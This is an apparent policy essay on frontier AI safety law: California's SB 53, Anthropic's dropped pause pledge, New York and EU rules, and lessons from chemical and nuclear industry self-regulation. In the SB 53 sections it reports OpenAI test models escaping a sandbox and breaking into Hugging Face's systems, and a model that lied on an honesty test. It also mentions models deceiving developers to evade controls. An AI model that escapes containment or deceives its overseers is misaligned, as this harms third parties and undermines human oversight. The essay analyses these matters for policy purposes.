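California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights.

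The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. The law would probably not cover biased hiring, or the deaths of 1,000 people with brain bleeds whom a chatbot had told to rest at home.

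Within those limits, SB 53 makes a company's own statements binding. A large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

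The attorney general cannot observe work inside a laboratory, so the law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a violation. Developers must send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public cannot see these summaries.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches each subject, but sets no minimum level of safety. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model that gives useful help with a pathogen in more than 1% of tests, and another writes that it will "carefully consider" the same results. If both release models that help in 2% of tests, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

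The first company can also change its framework without anyone's approval. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't specify what counts as a good reason. The company could presumably raise the limit to 3%, release the model the next day, and explain the change four weeks later.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its frontier framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes its central commitment, which "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Later versions kept the idea of pausing until Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which replaced the earlier policy on 24 February 2026.

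The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

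Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains two narrower promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is two months behind, when the pressure to hurry is likely to be strongest. A later update clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

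Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development.

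Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it would break. The company kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund still accept that a pledge to pause made it more embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else.

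Anthropic says its old policy prompted it to develop filters meant to block help with biological weapons, which it introduced in May 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable. The company dropped the pledge before the more expensive requirements applied, so the pledge seems to have influenced its conduct mainly while compliance was affordable.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed the pledge, but the law probably made no difference. Anthropic (2025) had endorsed the bill, and on 19 December 2025 it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge, would remain "our voluntary safety policy". The duty to follow a published framework therefore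 applied to the compliance document and not to the pledge.

Even if Anthropic had put the pledge in the compliance document, it could have removed the pledge by publishing a new version and giving its reasons, which is roughly what it did with the voluntary policy. The pledge would have been legally enforceable only until that change. If the company had continued training without the required safeguards in January, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million, but the same conduct would have been lawful in March.

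The ban on false statements is slightly broader, because it covers anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic said it was following its voluntary policy and knew that it wasn't, the attorney general could probably sue over the statement.

### New York, Illinois and the EU code of practice

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the company's framework said, but that ban was removed during negotiations with the governor.

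Illinois has added an independent audit, but as under the White House accord, an auditor can only be as strict as the rules the company wrote for itself. Gallagher makes the same point in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies. She writes that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is easy to satisfy. She reads it as attaching no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to safeguards, which could be true even if she is right.

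The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The law still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies.

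Under the safety chapter, a signatory must write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and report on each model before releasing it. It also promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the severe risks acceptable. Anthropic therefore remains committed in Europe to something close to the pledge it dropped in February, although it sets most of the criteria for acceptable risk itself. The AI Office can question those criteria, which California's attorney general has no clear power to do.

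The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so companies have little experience of how strictly it interprets the code.

### The first tests of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated its cyber capability "High". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no action over the release is publicly known.

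The dispute shows how a company can benefit from its own unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, though a judge might reason similarly. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that a breach would be embarrassing because the law asks a company only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

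A precise limit leaves less room for argument. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. If SB 53 had been in force and covered xAI, the attorney general would have had a good case.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. Most of the incidents a developer must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which this one did not. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around its controls,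 unless it does so during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so whether the exception applied is debatable.

This gap was deliberate. One of the late amendments listed by the California Assembly narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Those categories therefore exclude near misses that might have warned regulators.

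### When a safety claim is false

Consumer-protection law can cover statements that SB 53 doesn't, including claims about bias. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to show that a deceptive claim injured anyone. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision, a face recognition developer, of falsely advertising that its software had no gender or racial bias. The agency alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this and had trained the software on the faces of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed.

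IntelliVision settled, and the order became final in January 2025. It bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance for different groups, and requires reliable tests to support such claims. IntelliVision paid no fine, because the commission generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim, but breaking the order could cost it more than $50,000 per violation. The order doesn't require the company to make its software less biased. If tests showed a large gap in error rates between groups, IntelliVision could comply by no longer advertising that there is none.

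The commission can also cancel an order when its leadership changes. In December 2025, it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which it had accused of offering a writing tool that helped customers produce fake reviews.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and violations of a state consumer law, the Unfair Competition Law. The article doesn't mention SB 53. Bonta claims OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its models were escaping while it assured the public its testing was under strict control. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes this as an accusation of deceptive safety claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out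 for a problem every major laboratory has found.

The older laws may be more useful to Bonta than the new one. A court can order a company to end a public nuisance, so he could obtain changes to OpenAI's testing, whereas SB 53 provides only for a monetary penalty. The court has not ruled on any of his claims. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories over possible dangers to consumers, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

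### Cost, ageing rules and weaker promises

Businesses object most often to the cost of the EU Act. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements and verifying compliance would cost a provider about €9,000 to €14,500 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or 5% to 9% of its price. A small company without a quality-management system would pay far more to set one up. This is a serious burden for a start-up, but a hospital would also bear some cost if its software missed more bleeds.

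The Commission expected a customer to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on oversight, which may be too low. At €60 an hour, €8,000 pays for about 133 hours of a doctor's time. If the cardiologist spent fifteen minutes on each case, a list of 40 would take her ten hours, and the money would run out after 13 lists. Customers will therefore be tempted to choose faster reviews that provide no protection.

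Cost is a weaker objection to SB 53, because its main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, most of which had already published frameworks.

A better objection is that detailed rules go out of date. The Commission proposed the EU Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. Supporters of SB 53 answer that it requires companies to publish and follow a framework but lets them update their tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that legislators who act early may choose bad rules and those who wait may act too late. It proposes letting companies design their safeguards and having public bodies check their claims, which also produces evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute,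 a conservative think tank, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point.

This is persuasive for methods of testing, which change every few months, but less so for the level of harm a society will accept. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours has lasted for decades while aircraft changed a great deal. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, thinks technologists should lead because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but doesn't want companies to write the standards they must meet. Gallagher suggests a middle course based on American accounting, in which a private expert body writes the standards under a public regulator's supervision.

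The most troubling objection to SB 53 is that, like the law on deceptive claims, it gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Anthropic's separation of its legal filing from its statement of ambitions is consistent with this, but the two documents may be separate because they have different purposes. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This is also consistent with the objection, but competition alone could explain it, and Anthropic blamed competition.

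The small penalty reduces this incentive, but only because it also makes the law easier to ignore. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be around $600 million. Raising California's penalty would make companies take their frameworks more seriously, but they would probably also commit to less in them. A legislature can avoid that trade-off only by specifying some minimum content itself, as the EU's code does in part and as the ban in New York's original bill would have done.

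Federal politicians may block or override state AI laws. President Trump signed an order in late 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). An order can't repeal a state statute, but the federal government can challenge state laws in court or withhold some federal money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, and according to Gallagher it proposed no federal duty to publish a framework or have it verified. California Attorney General Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

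Companies reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules, and Anthropic, which supported SB 53, would also prefer a single federal law. So far the differences between states are modest, because New York and Illinois largely followed California. SB 53 already gives way to federal law, and to federal contracts that directly conflict with it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers could again treat their frameworks as voluntary in the US, though those that sell their models in Europe would still have to explain themselves to the AI Office.

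## Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power: evidence on accidents and pollution

AI developers' frameworks are too new for anyone to have measured whether they reduce harm. Nuclear operators started a voluntary safety programme in 1979 and chemical companies started one a decade later, so researchers have many years of accident and pollution records to examine. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, probably reduced accidents in its early years, but there is no good evidence that it reduced pollution. American nuclear plants became much more reliable after their operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although regulators were also changing the rules at the time.

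### What Responsible Care required

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the whole industry, because most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade body, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

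The American programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. Companies had to carry out the practices but could set their own targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

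Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

Outsiders had trouble checking even simple requirements. In 1992, campaigners called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other chemical companies, but the reviewers did not audit member companies or look for breaches of regulations. Independent certification became compulsory only from 2005.

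### Who joined, and why it matters

A simple comparison of members with other companies would be misleading because companies chose whether to join, a problem researchers call self-selection. A heavy polluter might join to improve its image, making members look worse even if the programme worked. Or a company that had already ordered new filters might join for the publicity, and the programme would get credit for the filters.

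King and Lenox studied emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied emissions again with more years of data in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), and studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). All three studies compared American chemical plants whose owners had joined Responsible Care with plants whose owners had not.

| Study | Outcome | Plants and companies | Years | Estimated effect of membership |
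|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Emissions, weighted by toxicity | 3,606 plants, about 1,500 companies | 1987–1996 | Slower improvement, or no clear difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Pollution, weighted by toxicity | 3,278 plants, 1,759 companies | 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital | 2,963 plants, 1,867 companies | 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, or 0.66 fewer with a different method |

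### Emissions and pollution

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a record of the emissions that US law requires factories to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and the type of chemical it made. Members' plants tended to emit more than predicted, so dirtier companies had been more likely to join.

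After 1990, companies outside the programme sped up their annual emissions reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by about 2. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Many members could therefore have truthfully advertised a large reduction that the programme had probably not caused.

To deal with self-selection, King and Lenox also compared each company before and after it joined or left the programme. In this comparison, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies changed status during the study, so the method could easily have missed a real effect. They were cautious about claiming that the programme made pollution worse, but more confident that it had not helped. They also mentioned that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would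 have made them look dirtier.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that influence whether a company joins Responsible Care but should not affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier version of their work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey that must clean up because of local pressure. Dow then has less to lose by joining the programme, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If many plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the reason.

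The study instead found that plants owned by Responsible Care members polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The method is unreliable if a company such as Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana, but that would make Responsible Care look better than it was, so it can't easily explain the increase.

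The size of the increase is less certain. In the earlier version, which measured air pollution per employee in a somewhat smaller sample, the average effect was not statistically significant and probably lay between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Neither version supports the claim that Responsible Care substantially reduced pollution.

### Accidents

In the raw figures, members had serious accidents at a higher rate than other companies, about 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. But members tended to own larger plants in more polluting parts of the industry, so a fair comparison had to account for the greater danger at those plants.

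Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again looked for something that affected whether a company joined but should not itself affect the outcome. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal air-pollution rules already required it to reduce. A company with a high share had to spend money on cleaner air whether it joined or not, so membership cost it little extra. They argued that the share should not affect accidents, because a device that burns off waste gas does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from overheating. But a company that rebuilt its equipment to meet the air rules might also have replaced some dangerous valves, and they would then wrongly credit Responsible Care for the safety improvement.

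With this method, they estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and had 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69%. This effect is surprisingly large, since it implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as other companies. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, their presentation of the study, reports the result as significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers use. The reduction in fatal accidents was not significant.

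Matching members' plants with others that had similar recorded characteristics gave a smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30% of what members would otherwise have had. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, but this estimate is more credible than the larger one.

### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

A company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite an average of $26 million in property damage per accident in the chemical and petrochemical industries. Even with the smaller estimate, membership would save a plant about $170,000 a year on average, before counting injuries, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. That $26 million average may be too high for the smaller accidents in their study, but the plant's owner still has a financial reason to prevent them.

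Prevention can also be fairly cheap. Under Responsible Care, plants had to audit their own safety, and executives met regularly with peers who could pressure them. If a chief executive asks why an alarm was off for a month, managers will probably fix it. Workers will help, since they are the most likely to be hurt.

Pollution is different because people outside the company bear most of the harm. Suppose new equipment would cost a plant $2 million and prevent $5 million of illness in the surrounding town. If the emissions are legal and nobody can trace an illness to them, the owner would pay for the equipment and get nothing back. Several of the pollutants in the data were unregulated, and reducing them often required expensive new equipment.

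AI developers face both situations. If a model deletes its developer's code, the developer pays for the damage, so it would want to prevent this even without a promise. A patient whose brain bleed the software missed is more like the people in the town, unless the law makes the developer or the hospital pay. The chemical evidence suggests that a voluntary programme may help a company do what is already in its interest, but gives little reason to expect the company to make expensive changes for other people's benefit.

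### What certification added

The industry responded to the early studies by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Independent certification later covered the whole self-regulation programme, so researchers could test whether the lack of outside checks had been the problem.

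On average, third-party certification made no measurable difference to accidents or emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with other companies before and after 2005, using data on 1,136 plants, and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear average effect on emissions at 821 plants. An earlier draft of the 2019 study apparently found a reduction, so the result may depend on the method.

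In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues also found that membership itself no longer significantly reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that other companies had caught up.

Certifiers examined the company's management practices. A company could have an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. Auditors hired under the White House accord could miss the same weakness in an AI developer's controls.

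### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, because they realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from this shared danger and credits INPO with transforming nuclear safety.

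About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants inspects each nuclear plant. The team compares its findings with standards that go beyond federal rules and briefs the company's chief executive in person. The company also receives a written report and an overall grade. INPO has about 375 staff, or roughly four for each American reactor, and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025, according to its own chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

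INPO keeps its reports from the public. That may make staff more willing to admit mistakes, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade. According to Rees, the chief executives did see one another's grades, because INPO's president showed them at an annual meeting. An executive with a poor grade had to sit among colleagues who knew his plant endangered their business too.

If a company does not fix a serious problem, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and may finally suspend its membership. INPO also sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, which checks them for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant.

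The NRC can also close a plant. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that it had little confidence in the company's management, and the chairman and president soon left. King and Lenox, who quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "gorilla in the closet", report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

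### How much of the improvement INPO caused

Nuclear plants performed much better after 1979. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. A typical reactor had once had several emergency shutdowns a year, but these became rare. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

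The lack of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence, because such accidents were always rare. About 100 reactors running for 47 years make about 4,700 reactor-years. If the risk had stayed at one such accident per 2,000 reactor-years, there would still be about a 10% chance of having seen none.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through most of the thickness of the reactor's lid, leaving a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it in time.

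INPO's effect is much harder to measure than Responsible Care's because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no comparable plants outside the programme. Several other changes could explain part of the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better training, clearer control rooms and new equipment. Later, states opened electricity markets to competition and larger companies bought many of the plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that these two changes raised reactors' output by about 10%.

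Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power and is very critical of the NRC, thinks money was the main motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must help pay if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers. He argues that this made the companies insurers of one another, and that a plant outside INPO could hardly have bought insurance. But in 1979 the law capped each operator's contribution at $5 million per reactor per accident. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and its owner had only $300 million of insurance for this, so other utilities had more reason to fear an accident at their own plants than one elsewhere.

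Rees's explanation is more convincing because it includes both INPO's pressure and the regulator's power. At Peach Bottom, the NRC closed the plant, and INPO helped force out the people who had run it badly. This case does not show how much of the national improvement was due to either body.

### What AI developers have, and what they lack

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, of King and Lenox, has since listed what successful programmes have in common: outside pressure (such as the threat of regulation), impartial checks on whether members comply, and a way to agree on new rules. INPO also shows the value of a reputation that companies share and of results that inspectors can measure.

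AI developers partly share a reputation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating other laboratories as well. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts, and AI may be becoming one. But a business that loses confidence in one developer's model can often switch to another's within days, so an accident at one company may send customers to its rivals. Most nuclear utilities had no such rivals when they founded INPO, so they could help a badly run plant without losing business.

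A shared reputation can also encourage companies to spend money on publicity. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which pollution harmed only if people noticed. Overfishing, by contrast, depletes a fishing village's stock whether or not its neighbours notice.

Some companies also benefit without contributing. If five developers pay for careful testing and a sixth does not, the sixth still gains from the industry's better reputation. INPO may soon have this problem too. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, though others said they might.

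Developers have rarely inspected one another. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic made a useful start by testing each other's models and publishing the results. An INPO team would also study the company, and might ask how long a safety alarm went unanswered or whether the person responsible for safety had ever delayed a release. The Frontier Model Forum could organise such visits, but a Google engineer who spent three weeks inside OpenAI might learn training methods worth billions of dollars. Nuclear operators had fewer secrets of this kind. Developers could instead use independent inspectors or retired staff, provided these inspectors had enough technical knowledge and access.

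The forum also lacks strong sanctions. An expelled developer would be embarrassed but could keep selling its models. Insurance could give developers a stronger reason to inspect one another. A law could, for example, require every leading developer to pay up to $500 million towards the damage if any one of them caused a catastrophe. Each would want to know whether the others had secured their models, and an insurer could charge more to a company that refused inspection. Developers are unlikely to accept this liability unless a legislature imposes it.

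The effects of self-regulation are also hard to measure. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report emissions. For AI, the nearest equivalent is crash reports from self-driving cars, while the scores for the 2023 White House commitments counted what companies had disclosed. Catastrophes caused by AI models, like meltdowns, would probably be too rare to measure progress by. Developers could instead count warning signs, such as how often a model tries to leave its test environment per million tasks. They would have to use the same definition of an attempt and publish the number of tasks, or the company that looked hardest for attempts would appear the most dangerous.

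AI developers also have no single regulator with powers like the NRC's. The European Commission comes closest, because it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. No American agency has a comparable general power. After BP's 2010 spill, a US commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil drilling, and the commission's co-chairman wanted any new body to work alongside strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

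Good self-regulation can also lead a government to regulate less. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If companies built that culture partly because they feared the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken it. AI developers have not yet shown comparable results, but the White House already accepts that they should regulate themselves.
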